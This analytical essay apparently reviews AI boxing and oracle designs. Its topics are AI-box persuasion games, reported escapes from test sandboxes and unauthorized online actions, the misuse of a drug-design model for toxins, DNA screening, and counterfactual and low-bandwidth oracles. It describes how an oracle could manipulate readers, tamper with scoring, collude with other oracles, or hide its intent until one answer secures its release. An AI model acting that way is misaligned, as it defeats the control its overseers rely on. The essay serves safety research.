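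Yudkowsky won the first game in March 2002 and another that July, with $20 at stake. In *Shut up and do the impossible!*, he reports that people then began offering him thousands of dollars if he could persuade them. He played three more games, won one, lost two, and stopped because he disliked how he behaved when he started to lose. Other players' results are also mixed. A player known as Tuxedage reported two wins in *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, one as the AI and one as the gatekeeper. Tuxedage also played the AI in two games for money and lost both.

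These games refute the claim that no human could talk a determined gatekeeper into opening the box, but they are poor evidence about how often it would happen. Yudkowsky himself calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence". He played only five games, against opponents he had chosen, and his record was worse when they had a lot of money to lose. The rules forbid both players from revealing what they said, so outsiders can't judge which arguments worked or how seriously the gatekeepers took their role.

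A real box could be harder or easier to escape than the simulated one. A real gatekeeper would have far more at stake than $20, and a sensible laboratory would not let one person release the system alone. But the AI player was only human, could win only if the gatekeeper freely chose to let him out, and had a few hours, whereas a real system might have months.

Controlled experiments on persuasion are more informative, though none of them involved releasing an AI. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), people took a quiz while either an AI or a human tried to sway their answers. The AI, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, was more persuasive than humans who were paid to succeed, whether it argued for right or wrong answers. People followed its advice less over repeated rounds, once they had seen that it was unreliable. This is mildly encouraging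 for a gatekeeper who can check the AI's claims quickly, but not for one who learns only years later whether the advice was good.

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026) reports that several leading models could both raise and lower people's belief in conspiracy theories, and were not consistently better at lowering it. People whom the AI had misled rated it as more informative than did people whose beliefs it had corrected. Telling the models to give only accurate information greatly reduced their power to mislead. But that depends on the model following the instruction, and the overseers of a possibly hostile system can't count on it doing so.

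An AI system can win someone over without trying to. *How Do We Align an AGI Without Getting Socially Engineered?*, a 2022 forum essay, describes the case of Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who tested the company's language model LaMDA. He came to believe that it was a person, made confidential information about it public, invited a lawyer to represent it, and lost his job. Nobody had designed LaMDA to win him over, and it was much weaker than current models.

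### Technical isolation

Recent incidents give reason to doubt that technical isolation holds. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in July that models under test had reached the internet from an environment meant to isolate them, and Anthropic reported three incidents of its own in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). None of these environments was built to contain an oracle, so the incidents are better evidence of how well companies isolate their systems today than of how well it could be done.

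Some people think much better isolation is achievable. *I've updated towards AI boxing being surprisingly easy* proposes running the AI in a sandbox that removes every source of unpredictability, including clocks, network connections and random numbers. The program inside would then behave identically on every run and could learn nothing about the outside world except what people chose to tell it. According to the essay, a laboratory could do this with no noticeable loss of speed.

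The proposal also requires that the training data reveal nothing specific to our world. The data should be just as likely to occur in a universe with different physics, where octopus-like minds had built the AI. Games of Go that a system plays against itself meet this condition, and formal proofs plausibly do too, but human writing and biological data do not. The scheme may therefore be a good way to isolate a theorem prover, but it would exclude most of what a system needs to know to help with medicine, strategy or alignment research. It also controls only what the AI learns, not what people do with its answers.

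### Why owners would open the box

Kaj Sotala, who has written several papers on AI risk, complains that the debate concentrates on whether an AI can be contained and neglects whether its owners will keep it contained. He says the main academic papers, including *Thinking inside the box*, discuss only whether containment is feasible, and so give the impression that successful containment would be enough. He finds the argument that owners might not keep an AI contained much more compelling than the usual claim that nobody can contain a superintelligence.

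One response is that specialists never expected several organizations to own oracles safely for long. They wanted to know whether a single group that had the only oracle for perhaps six months could use it to save the world. They avoided saying this in public because it sounds like a request to let them run everything. If that is right, the specialists had the more realistic plan, but it only works for a group with a clear lead over everyone else.

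In *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who leads MIRI, argue that companies have a commercial incentive not to isolate their AI. An AI that can read people's email and browse the web earns more than one that can't, so companies connect their systems to the internet and let them run code. Smaller firms attach new models to every tool they can find. A company that held back would lose ground to a more reckless one. Yudkowsky and Soares write that fifteen years ago, skeptics insisted nobody would be foolish enough to give an advanced AI much freedom. They now find the idea that laboratories would try to box one "rather quaint".

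As a description of commercial AI in 2026, this is hard to dispute. Profit isn't the only pressure, either. OpenAI said that the strict controls it introduced after its July incident slowed its research. Even people who test AI for safety have reasons to connect it to the internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a test in which the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, deliberately gave a Claude model internet access, and the model took unauthorized actions online. Anthropic has called for a wider discussion of how to weigh the realism internet access adds to such tests against its risks.

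But this prediction is about how companies behave under present incentives, and Yudkowsky and Soares make it conditional on nothing radically changing course. A defender can answer that the owners need to hold out only for a limited time. Suppose there is a 5% chance each month that somebody opens the box or that it fails. It then has a 74% chance of lasting six months (0.95⁶), but less than a 5% chance of lasting five years. If three competing organizations each have such a box, and the risks are independent, the chance that all three last six months is only about 40%. These figures are invented, but they show why a plan that needs one box for six months is far more plausible than one that needs many boxes for years.

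Defenders can also propose a law requiring every developer to keep its most capable systems boxed, so that no company would lose business to a rival by doing so. The 2022 essay proposes something similar by agreement. All organizations able to build general AI would adopt boxes that had done well in tests and accept the same level of escape risk, so that nobody gained by being careless. The essay says this would be difficult but not impossible. Such a rule would also need inspectors who could tell whether a box was closed, and it would have to bind every country with a serious AI industry. Buying time with a box would then depend on much of the international cooperation that a halt would need.

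### Channels opened for study

Even owners with no commercial motive would have to relax the AI's isolation a little, because they want to learn from it. The 2022 essay argues that any channel researchers open to study an AI also lets the AI influence them. Whether they read its answers or use an interpretability tool, which is software for examining a network's internal workings, what they see may lead them to weaken the isolation. Each additional researcher who reads the output is another person the AI could persuade.

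The essay's rule is to open a channel only if its expected benefit is greater than its expected cost:

*B > Δp × L*

Here *B* is the scientific value of the channel, *Δp* is how much it raises the probability of escape, and *L* is the loss if the AI escapes. (The essay states the rule in words.) Suppose an escape would be a million times as bad as a typical experiment is good. A channel that raises the probability of escape by one in 10,000 then carries an expected loss equal to the value of 100 experiments, so it would have to be more informative than that to be worth adding. The essay concludes that, if an AI is capable enough, a laboratory may do better to remove an interpretability tool or a researcher than to add one.

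The essay therefore proposes starting with automated tests that return a single percentage, and moving to richer channels only as confidence in the AI grows. Limits on how much an AI may say can themselves be designed in different ways. The essay acknowledges that the amount of information is a crude measure of danger, since people judge the same message better when they have time to think. It also says that an AI might be able to disguise its intentions in some channels but not others. For example, a tool that reads a network's internal activity may be fairly safe if the network cannot control what the tool displays.

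The rule is hard to apply because nobody can predict the value of an experiment or how persuasive a future AI will be. Researchers can open as many channels as they like to a weak system with little risk, but what they learn may not hold for stronger ones. Studying a strong system would produce far more relevant findings, but the channels would also be far more dangerous. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to use the time gained by boxing an AI to study it, since the research that would help most with a fundamental solution also needs the widest channels.

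## How a correct answer can do harm

Suppose the system cannot escape its box, its owners do not let it out, and it has no aim except to answer accurately. Its answers could still cause harm, because people act on them. In *Alignment of Language Agents*, Kenton, Everitt and colleagues (2021) challenged the view that a system limited to text can do little serious damage. They thought such a system was arguably safer than one that controls machinery, but the risks they listed include users misunderstanding its output or trusting it too much. An answer can also harm a user who understands it correctly, or help that user harm others.

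### A drug-design program turned to poisons

In 2021, the organizers of a Swiss conference on chemical and biological threats invited Collaborations Pharmaceuticals to explain how people might misuse drug-discovery AI. The company had a program that invented molecules and scored them, rewarding a predicted effect on a disease and penalizing predicted toxicity. For the talk, its researchers changed the penalty into a reward. In less than six hours, the program generated 40,000 molecules that met their threshold. Some were known chemical warfare agents, and the program predicted that some of the new ones would be even more toxic. Fabio Urbina and colleagues published the result in a 2022 article, which Sean Ekins, the company's head, reproduces in *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery*. In Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical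 Weapons*, Urbina said the process "wasn’t any different from something we had done before".

The program couldn't hold a conversation or make plans, and it had no hostile aim of its own. This narrowness gave no protection because the dangerous skill was part of the useful one. To avoid toxic molecules, a program has to predict which molecules are toxic. If its designers removed that ability, it would propose poisons by accident. Yudkowsky makes a similar point when he says that a system able to drive red cars will also be able to drive blue ones.

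The researchers made none of the 40,000 molecules, however, as King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022) explains. A review, *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, concludes that the study established how easily someone can redirect such a program, but not that any particular molecule was toxic. According to *Automated Parallel Synthesis Accelerates Virtual Screening Hit Discovery*, laboratory tests commonly confirm fewer than 20% of the drug candidates that software expects to bind to their target, and in many cases fewer than 5%. Predictions of toxicity may be more or less accurate. In *A different shade of grey* (2022), von Csefalvay objected that the world already has enough chemical warfare agents without AI inventing more. This is a fair point about chemical weapons, but it's less reassuring about fields in which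 a new discovery would give attackers something they don't already have.

Defenders of restricted AI can reply that scientists already know how to manage hazardous knowledge, and cite this study as an example. A Swiss government laboratory reviewed the article before the researchers submitted it. The researchers left out details, and the journal's editor and reviewers then cut more. Ekins still asks whether the researchers should have published at all. And such caution works only when the people who have the knowledge are few and responsible.

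### Biological design tools and DNA screening

Biological design tools are AI models, trained on biological data, that can design proteins and other parts of living things. An analysis described in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) counted 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools across 76 countries, with almost as many released in 2023 and 2024 as in the previous four years. The analysts assessed 57 of the most advanced in detail. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence for policymakers, states that 23% of the highest-performing tools had high potential for misuse, and that 61.5% of these were fully open source. That is only about 13 tools, 8 of them fully open source, but nobody can recall or confine a tool once people have downloaded it. Another survey in the report found that just 3% of 375 biological AI tools had any safeguards.

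It's much less clear how dangerous the tools' designs are in practice. Researchers have used one model to generate a substantially modified virus, but it infects bacteria rather than people. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that AI-generated designs often don't work and need testing. An attacker would also need equipment, materials and laboratory skill.

Those barriers may be getting lower. In *Deterrence by Resilience*, Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues (2026) argue that AI-enabled design, cheaper DNA synthesis and laboratory automation are giving more people capabilities that only state programs used to have. In *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*, Turner (2026) describes AutoDNA, a laboratory in Shanghai where AI agents turn plain-language requests into experiments. People built and stocked the laboratory, and they had to step in when some equipment failed. Turner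 points out that its developers haven't shown that novices could use it for dangerous work.

DNA screening is meant to stop dangerous designs from becoming physical objects. Laboratories often order synthetic DNA from specialist companies, which can check the customer and compare the order with sequences from dangerous pathogens and toxins. On 5 November 2026, the White House made this screening a condition of federal funding for the life sciences. According to *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from the nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative, funded researchers must buy from certified suppliers. These suppliers must screen every order of at least 50 nucleotides, the units of DNA. Machines that make DNA inside a laboratory must also block any job that an approved screener hasn't authorized. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

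The policy doesn't cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) describes an open letter in which the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI, among others, called for a law requiring screening. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that American rules could spread because foreign suppliers want access to the American market. But biosecurity specialist Gigi Gronvall worries that there are other ways to make dangerous pathogens. 王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, reports her view that screening is necessary but only one measure among many, and that vaccines and hospital preparedness also need more money.

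Evidence on whether screening can recognize AI-designed sequences is fairly encouraging. Horvitz (2026), in *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, reports a test of four screening programs recently updated to handle AI-altered versions of dangerous proteins. Two reliably detected fragments as short as 50 nucleotides, and upgrades improved the other two. Horvitz still calls for new approaches because AI design keeps advancing. NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility* describes one possible aid, a watermark Google DeepMind developed for AI-designed proteins, which helps only if the designer uses a tool that adds it.

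Screening is therefore a good defense against hazardous answers that require materials, and it would still work if an oracle's answer leaked. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) calls for more than 80% of suppliers to screen orders and customers by 2030, but coverage would still be incomplete if the field met that target. Screening also doesn't help with answers that need no materials, such as a working program for breaking into a computer.

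Safeguards also take a long time to develop. Researchers synthesized poliovirus in 2002, and the binding federal policy on screening came 24 years later, in 2026. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) describes American screening practices after the synthesis as a series of reactive steps. If oracles produced hazardous discoveries much faster than people do, institutions that react this slowly would fall behind.

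### When users carry out what they can't follow

On the If Anyone Builds It website, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a boxed AI that can talk to only one person, Alice. Its owners hope she will help them get miraculous technology from it. If the technology is beyond anything people could invent, Alice will almost certainly have to do many things she doesn't fully understand. Yudkowsky and Soares say the AI can then act in the world through Alice, who serves as its "arms and legs."

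Yudkowsky and Soares are making a version of the safe-but-useless argument, that any channel that lets an AI do useful things in the world also lets it do harmful ones. People often read this more narrowly, as a claim that the AI would manipulate Alice. Yudkowsky and Soares do think it probably could.

The argument concerns an AI that would use Alice for its own ends. If the AI has no hostile aim, the danger is smaller, but Alice still can't foresee the side effects of what she does. The argument also assumes that Alice can't control what an invention does if she can't follow how it works. Whether that's true depends a great deal on the invention.

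Doctors often use treatments that nobody can explain. They prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone worked out how it relieves pain. If an oracle proposed a new drug, researchers could test it on cells, animals and then volunteers, comparing people who took it with people who didn't. Researchers did the early part of this with *SyntheMol-RL*, a program that designs antibiotics. They ordered 248 different compounds, some chosen by the program and others by rival methods or at random, and ran laboratory tests on the 196 they could obtain. They could measure how well the compounds worked without knowing how the program made its choices.

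Trials are good at finding common harms that appear quickly, but they can easily miss rare ones. Suppose a drug seriously harms one patient in 10,000, and 3,000 people take it in a trial. The chance that the trial includes a case is about 26% (1 − 0.9999³⁰⁰⁰). If 10 million people then take the drug, it will harm about 1,000 of them. A two-year trial would also miss an effect that takes ten years to appear. Animal tests only partly fill these gaps because, as *From Algorithms to Assets* notes, results can differ between species.

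Ordinary drugs carry these risks too, but doctors can introduce a drug gradually, watch for problems and withdraw it. So if the oracle isn't hostile, the drug case largely answers Yudkowsky and Soares. Alice may act for the system, but other people can stop her if something goes wrong.

A machine that nobody can explain is a harder case. In *The Fusion Power Generator Scenario*, a forum essay, someone asks a future language model to design a cheap fusion generator that people can build in a garage. The design works, and the user shares the plans online. Nobody thought to ask whether it could easily be turned into a bomb. The model would have said yes, but it didn't mention this because nobody asked. Soon anyone can build a nuclear weapon at home.

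The generator would have passed every test, because the danger comes from what other people could do with the design. A drug trial can focus on one use in one kind of body, but testers can't try every possible use of a machine. And while a drug can be withdrawn from pharmacies, no one can make people forget a design they have read.

The author concludes that an AI isn't safe if its safety depends on users asking the right questions. People most need a powerful AI for problems too complicated for them to understand, which are also the problems they are least likely to know what to ask about. The author compares a safe AI to a table saw that stops when it touches skin. The designer has to get that feature right once, whereas an ordinary saw relies on every user being careful every time.

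One commenter replied that no tool is safe in everyone's hands, and that accidents have probably become rarer over the centuries as people learned to prevent them. AI could help them keep learning. This argument is convincing for accidents that people can survive and study, but much less so when the first serious accident is irreversible. Another commenter said that the scenario is about the spread of dangerous technology rather than misaligned AI, and that the remedy is to restrict access to the model. Restricting access would keep the model's designs from people who want bombs, but it wouldn't stop well-meaning users from publishing a design they don't realize is dangerous.

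Before acting on any answer, users could also ask a general question such as "What is the worst that could happen if we publish this?" In the fusion story, that would probably have been enough. It would help only with dangers that the system knows about and can explain.

A system trained to imitate human writing might miss the danger in a generator design if people who notice the danger don't publish. One commenter supposed that 99% of people who invented a dangerous generator would notice the danger and keep quiet. The articles explaining how to build one would then come from the other 1%, so a model asked to write such an article would imitate an inventor who hadn't noticed.

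The operators could also stick to safer questions, such as asking for an antibiotic or a proof, and avoid requesting any machine whose effects they can't limit. This removes most of the danger of acting without understanding, provided they can tell which questions are safe. But it could also rule out the powerful new technology that would make an oracle useful for buying time.

### Helping defenders without helping attackers

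When an oracle has many users, some may ask harmful questions. Ideally, it would help people protect themselves without helping anyone who wants to hurt them. Mattsson, Berker and colleagues (2026) start with an everyday example in *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety*. They told Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 that they wanted to make a coworker unhappy and asked for strategies, and it refused. When they said instead that they suspected a coworker wanted to make *them* unhappy and asked what strategies to expect, it gave them a list, which a bully could have obtained by making the same claim.

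To find out whether a cleverer answer could avoid the problem, Mattsson and colleagues model a game in which the attacker loses whatever the defender gains. A table *A* gives the defender's payoff for every combination of moves. Both sides can choose among their moves at random, the defender with probabilities *p* and the attacker with probabilities *q*. The best average payoff that the defender can guarantee is:

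*v(A) = maxₚ min_q pᵀAq*

In other words, she chooses the probabilities that do best against the attacker's most damaging response. Both players know the table, but they may not have enough computing power to find their best strategies. The AI has no such limit and can publish advice. Mattsson and colleagues prove that the following can't all be true:

1. The advice always lets the defender find her best strategy.
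2. In at least one game, the advice doesn't let the attacker find his.
3. The AI can't tell the players apart, so both get the same advice and can interpret it equally well.

The proof assumes that the attacker can compute anything the defender can. He can therefore use the published advice to work out her best strategy. In almost all such games, he can then see which of his own moves are worth considering and find the right probabilities by solving a set of linear equations. As far as anyone knows, that is easier than working out his strategy from scratch. He can do it in every game, so the second condition fails.

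Another of their games shows how advice reveals information to an opponent. A defender must divide units of various strengths between two targets, L and R. The attacker then attacks one target with exactly half the defender's total strength. The stronger side wins, a coin toss settles a tie at L, and the defender wins a tie at R. The defender would benefit from splitting her strength exactly in half, but when the numbers are large, it can be extremely hard to tell whether she can. If the AI publishes an even split, the attacker learns that one exists and can attack L more often.

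Suppose a win is worth 1 and a loss −1. Without advice, a defender who can't find an even split can guarantee an average of 0. If only she gets the advice, and the attacker keeps choosing each target half the time, she can average ½. If both get it, the attacker chooses L two-thirds of the time, which limits her average to ⅓. Publishing the advice helps the attacker respond, but the defender is still better off than with no advice. The theorem rules out perfectly selective help, but that doesn't mean an oracle should refuse to help defenders in public.

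Public advice can also be worthless to the defender. In another game, two players each search one of two places for treasure and share it if they both find it. With no information, each gets half on average. If only the defender knows where the treasure is, the defender's average share rises to three-quarters, because the attacker guesses correctly only half the time. If the AI tells both players, each gets half, the same as with no information.

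An oracle could instead publish only the facts that favor defenders. Mattsson and colleagues describe a game with four equally likely situations, where knowing the situation lets the defender win in two and the attacker win in the other two. If the AI reveals the situation only when it is one of the first two, the defender's average rises from ½ to ¾. But somebody has to work out which facts help which side, and the best way to do this can be very hard to compute, even in simple security games.

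An oracle can also reveal information by refusing to answer. In one example, a defender is equally likely to be strong or weak, and the attacker doesn't know which. Without an AI, the attacker makes a minor attack and the defender gets a payoff of 2. An AI acting in her interest will announce when she is strong, which deters the attacker. But when it says nothing, he concludes that she is weak and launches a major attack. With the AI, her payoff is 3 when she is strong and −10 when she is weak, an average of −3.5. She would do better if the AI could commit in advance to saying nothing in either case, so fixed rules about what an oracle will discuss may be safer than case-by-case judgment.

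Vetting users is a more direct solution, because the AI no longer has to give everyone the same advice. Mattsson and colleagues note that AI companies already give some approved users early access to their most advanced models. *BioFirewall* (2026) describes a similar framework for biological design tools, in which access depends on how risky a tool is and whether the user is legitimate.

Vetting suits the version of the proposal in which one cautious group controls the only oracle, because the group wouldn't need to answer strangers. But some answers become public when people use them. For example, if the oracle finds a flaw in widely used software, the group has to distribute a repair, and attackers can study the repair to find the flaw, which is still present in computers that haven't been repaired yet.

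If an oracle has to serve unvetted people, it must judge their intentions itself. It could ask follow-up questions that a real victim would find easy to answer. But an attacker could make up a story, or behave well for several conversations to get valuable advice later. Mattsson and colleagues also mention making the advice less precise, but that would hinder honest users too.

Even an oracle that could identify its users would need a way to decide whom to help. Mattsson and colleagues point out that a defender might use the oracle's advice to attack the original attacker. To handle such cases well, the oracle would need sound judgment about who deserves help, and its developers would have to solve part of the alignment problem to give it that judgment.

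## Designs that limit what an oracle gains or says

People can cause harm by acting on an honest oracle's answers. An oracle trained by reward could also have its own reason to influence its readers, because changing the world sometimes earns it more reward than describing the world correctly. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) proposes two designs to prevent this. A counterfactual oracle gains nothing by influencing its readers, and a low-bandwidth oracle can't say enough to influence them much.

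Armstrong and O'Rourke assume a worst case in which an arbitrarily intelligent oracle sits in a perfect box and would get the highest possible reward for escaping. They also assume that at least one answer it could give would eventually lead people to release it. An ordinary oracle in this position would find that answer and give it.

### Rewarding only the answers nobody reads

If the operators always switched the oracle off before reading its answer, it would gain nothing from anything its readers did. But it would also have no reason to answer well. The counterfactual oracle gets around this with an occasional random event called an erasure:

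1. People ask about a quantity *F* that a machine can measure later, such as a company's profit next quarter. The oracle gives an answer *o*.
2. Usually there is no erasure. The operators shut the oracle down with a reward of zero, and only then read the answer.
3. Occasionally there is an erasure, and nobody ever reads the answer. An automatic system waits until *F* is known and rewards the oracle according to how close *o* was.

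The reward is:

*R = I_E × S(F, o)*

Here *E* is the erasure, and *I_E* is 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't. *S* is a proper scoring rule, which means that a forecaster gets the best average score by reporting the expected value of *F*. A common example is minus the squared error, −(*F* − *o*)². If *F* has an average of *μ* that doesn't depend on the answer, the average score is:

*−(variance of F) − (μ − o)²*

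The oracle can't change the first term, so it does best by answering *μ*, which makes the second term zero.

This reasoning fails if publishing the answer changes *F*, and the erasures are meant to prevent that. The oracle gets zero whenever people read its answer, so its reward depends only on the cases where the answer goes unread and can't influence *F*. Its best answer is therefore the expected value of *F* given *E*, or what would happen if nobody read the answer. A message that persuaded people to open the box would earn nothing, because the oracle's reward is already set to zero by the time they read it.

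*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) calls the two cases "read mode" and "reward mode", and concludes that this oracle's incentives are safer than those of an ordinary question-answering system. They are not completely safe, because an oracle that could tamper with the automatic scoring would still have a reason to do so. In *Epiphenomenal Oracles Ignore Holes in the Box*, SilentCal (2018) argues that the design puts no limits on how the oracle works out its answer, so the oracle might break out through its hardware to get more computing power. SilentCal's alternative, which the post labels "likely wrong", is an oracle that is certain its actions affect nothing and so sees no point in breaking out.

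### Predictions that change what they predict

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the counterfactual design by training a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody read the prediction, the companies made profits of 25, 24 and so on down to 0. If people read it, investors and customers reacted, and each company made 70% of what it would otherwise have made plus 60% of the predicted figure. The network learned only from predictions that nobody read. Its error fell to zero on those predictions but not on the ones people read.

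If a company would make 6 when nobody reads the prediction, the trained oracle predicts 6. Once people read this, the company makes 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8. A prediction of 10.5 would have come true, since 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. Such a prediction is self-fulfilling, meaning it is correct because people read it. The counterfactual oracle never makes self-fulfilling predictions on purpose, but as a result, every profitable company in the experiment makes 30% more than the oracle predicts.

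Whether this matters depends on the question. It makes no difference to a forecast of a hurricane's path, which nobody can change. It can even be an advantage when people ask about dangers. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask an oracle about future risks want predictions that turn out false because somebody acted on them. For example, an oracle might predict that a dam will fail if nobody reads its warning, and engineers who read the warning can then repair the dam. The design is much less helpful for predicting how rivals will respond to a plan based on the oracle's advice. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory* (Heitzig, 2026) objects that once people have read an answer, the assumption that nobody would read it is false, so the answer doesn't describe the actual world.

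Rewarding the oracle instead for the accuracy of predictions that people read brings back the motive for manipulation, because the oracle can then gain by making the world more predictable, as *Underspecification of Oracle AI* explains. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) shows that when predictions affect outcomes, the forecast with the best expected score generally differs from what the forecaster believes.

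Suppose, for example, that a startup's chance of success is 15 percentage points plus half of whatever probability the oracle publishes. A forecast of 30% would be self-fulfilling, with an average squared error of 0.21. A forecast of 0% would reduce the startup's chance to 15% and the average squared error to 0.15. The oracle would get a better score by wrongly telling investors that the startup was certain to fail, because the outcome is easier to predict when the chance of success is 15% than when it is 30%.

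Better scoring rules can partly fix this. Oesterheld and colleagues found that when a question has two possible outcomes and the oracle's influence is limited, some rules make the highest-scoring forecast arbitrarily close to one that is correct after publication. They also proved that no rule can do this for questions with more than two outcomes.

Even an oracle that published only self-fulfilling forecasts might have several to choose from. In Heitzig's example, a founder asks how likely her startup is to succeed, and forecasts of 10%, 80% and 90% would each come true if published. By picking one, the oracle makes a decision about her future. Heitzig proposes that it instead report a range, chosen by a fixed rule so that the report stays correct even if readers act on only part of it. Under one version of the rule, the range for the company above would be 6 to 10.5, assuming that announcing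 a range has no effect beyond those of the numbers in it. For the startup, a version that includes every self-fulfilling forecast gives a range of 10% to 90%. The oracle then has no decision to make, but the founder learns very little.

Bengio and colleagues would have the scaffold, the readable program around their Predictor, choose among self-fulfilling answers. The Predictor would estimate what would happen if each candidate answer were published, and the scaffold would then choose by written rules that people could audit. Someone would still have to decide which futures the rules should favor.

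Another approach is to ask a predictor what would happen under each of several actions, so that the readers' reaction is part of the question. Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, shows by example how the predictor could still manipulate the choice. One action has a 50% chance of a good result and another has 25%. If the predictor reports these probabilities, people choose the first action, which is as hard to predict as a coin toss. If it instead reports only a 20% chance for the first action, they choose the second, and its average score under a standard logarithmic rule improves from −0.69 to −0.56. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) analyzes a case with the same probabilities. The predictor's record looks perfect because its forecast for the chosen action is accurate and nobody tries the other one.

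Hudson's remedy is to use at least two predictors and score each on how much more accurate it is than the others. Steering people toward a predictable action then improves every predictor's accuracy equally, so none gains by it. Hudson proves that only this kind of competitive scoring can work without building in preferences about the outcomes. In a simulation with eight actions and eight outcomes, predictors trained in the ordinary way learned to manipulate the choice, while competitive scoring prevented this and gave the user better results. However, the proof assumes that all the predictors know the true probabilities, and the simulation was tiny. The remedy also relies on the predictors competing with each other, and copies of a system that aimed to escape might not compete.

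Developers could train a predictor only on historical data, so that it never earns a reward by influencing anything. But Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues point out in *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) that such data also contains no cases that would teach the predictor to ignore its influence. Its behavior once people start acting on its predictions therefore depends on how it generalizes. Hudson adds that a predictor might learn to search for high-scoring answers, or that competition between companies might favor predictors that make themselves look accurate.

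### The cost of erasures

The counterfactual oracle learns only from answers that are erased before anyone reads them. At an erasure rate of 1%, 1,000 training signals take about 100,000 questions. A rate of 50% would reduce this to about 2,000 questions, but half the answers would be lost. Armstrong and O'Rourke allow the oracle to answer many questions at once, which reduces the number of sessions but not the number of questions. Training on long forecasts takes even longer, because an erased prediction about the next five years gives no signal for five years.

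*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* proposes an oracle whose answers are erased only in the imaginary world it uses for planning, so people could read every real answer. But designers would need to edit the system's model of the world, and nobody knows how to do that reliably inside a large neural network. Arbital's *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data* describes a related but more practical design. People label a small random sample of cases and keep training the system on them. They choose each case only after the system has dealt with it, so the system can't know in advance which cases will be used for training.

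Erasures also restrict what people can ask. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of whether a medical treatment will work. The oracle has a reason to answer well only if people test the treatment after an erasure and the result reaches the automatic scoring system. Answers about share prices, weather and formal proofs are easy to score, but the system could score an answer about whether a proposed alignment method would control a superintelligence only if somebody built a superintelligence.

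When an erasure hides an answer that people badly need, they can't safely put the same question to a second oracle. The first oracle might foresee this and predict a world in which people read the second oracle's answer, so its forecast would no longer be free of influence. At a 1% erasure rate, engineers would therefore have to leave about one dam warning in a hundred unread. The problem also extends beyond one laboratory. Hubinger and colleagues worry that even if nobody reads one predictor's output, other AI systems may anticipate it and people may act on those systems' outputs.

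Nobody can confirm that an oracle rewarded with *R* actually wants to maximize *R*. This is the most serious difficulty, and it applies to any trained system. Erasures give some protection, because a manipulative answer that happens to be erased will probably score badly. But a system that wanted to escape could answer accurately for years and then give a single manipulative answer. At a 1% erasure rate, people would have a 99% chance of reading it.

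### Limiting what the oracle can say

A low-bandwidth oracle chooses from a list of permitted answers, which excludes anything that might lead to the oracle's release. In the most extreme version, it answers one question with yes or no. To allow longer answers, the designers could estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message and permit only shorter ones. The safety of this version depends on that estimate, and nobody knows how to make one for a system much cleverer than themselves.

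Short answers can still be valuable if people supply the options. Twenty yes-or-no answers are enough to pick out one of 1,048,576 candidate drugs. People read every answer, so the oracle learns from each one without any erasures. If it has to name the company whose shares will rise most in a week, Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest this reward:

*R = (|L| − r) / (|L| − 1)*

Here |*L*| is the number of companies on the list and *r* is the rank of the company the oracle named. The oracle earns 1 for naming the best performer and 0 for naming the worst.

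The reward can also depend on human judgment, which the counterfactual oracle's automatic scoring rules out. For example, a funder could ask which research project is most likely to succeed, then fund both the oracle's choice and another project picked at random. The reward would depend on how much better the funder thought the oracle's choice turned out. This covers many more of the questions that matter, but it would give the oracle a reason to choose projects that impress the funder.

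Self-fulfilling predictions become possible again because people read the answers. For example, naming a company may make its shares rise. Armstrong and O'Rourke recommend asking questions whose best answer would be the same if the oracle said nothing. The worst questions are those where the oracle can make an unlikely outcome likely by naming it.

The oracle must also be myopic, meaning that it optimizes only its reward for the current answer. Otherwise it could give a series of answers that are harmless separately but together lead to its release. Even if designers could verify myopia, it would not prevent self-fulfilling predictions. Hubinger and colleagues note that a predictor optimizing only its current answer still does best by choosing a prediction that makes the predicted outcome very likely.

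Several myopic oracles could still collude. Armstrong and O'Rourke imagine designers who trust any message of up to five bits (32 possible messages) but have a question with 1,024 possible answers. The designers ask one oracle for the first half of the answer and another for the second. This is no problem if they can check and reward the first half before running the second oracle. But if they can judge only the whole answer, each oracle can supply half of a dangerous message, and both will gain when people read it and release the oracles.

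Two answers can also be unsafe together without containing any hidden message. Suppose the managers of a mine ask one oracle whether to shut down the main pump for repairs, and another whether to shut down the backup. A yes to only one question is harmless, but if both oracles answer yes and the managers shut down both pumps, the mine floods. Checking each answer separately against a list of safe ones won't catch this.

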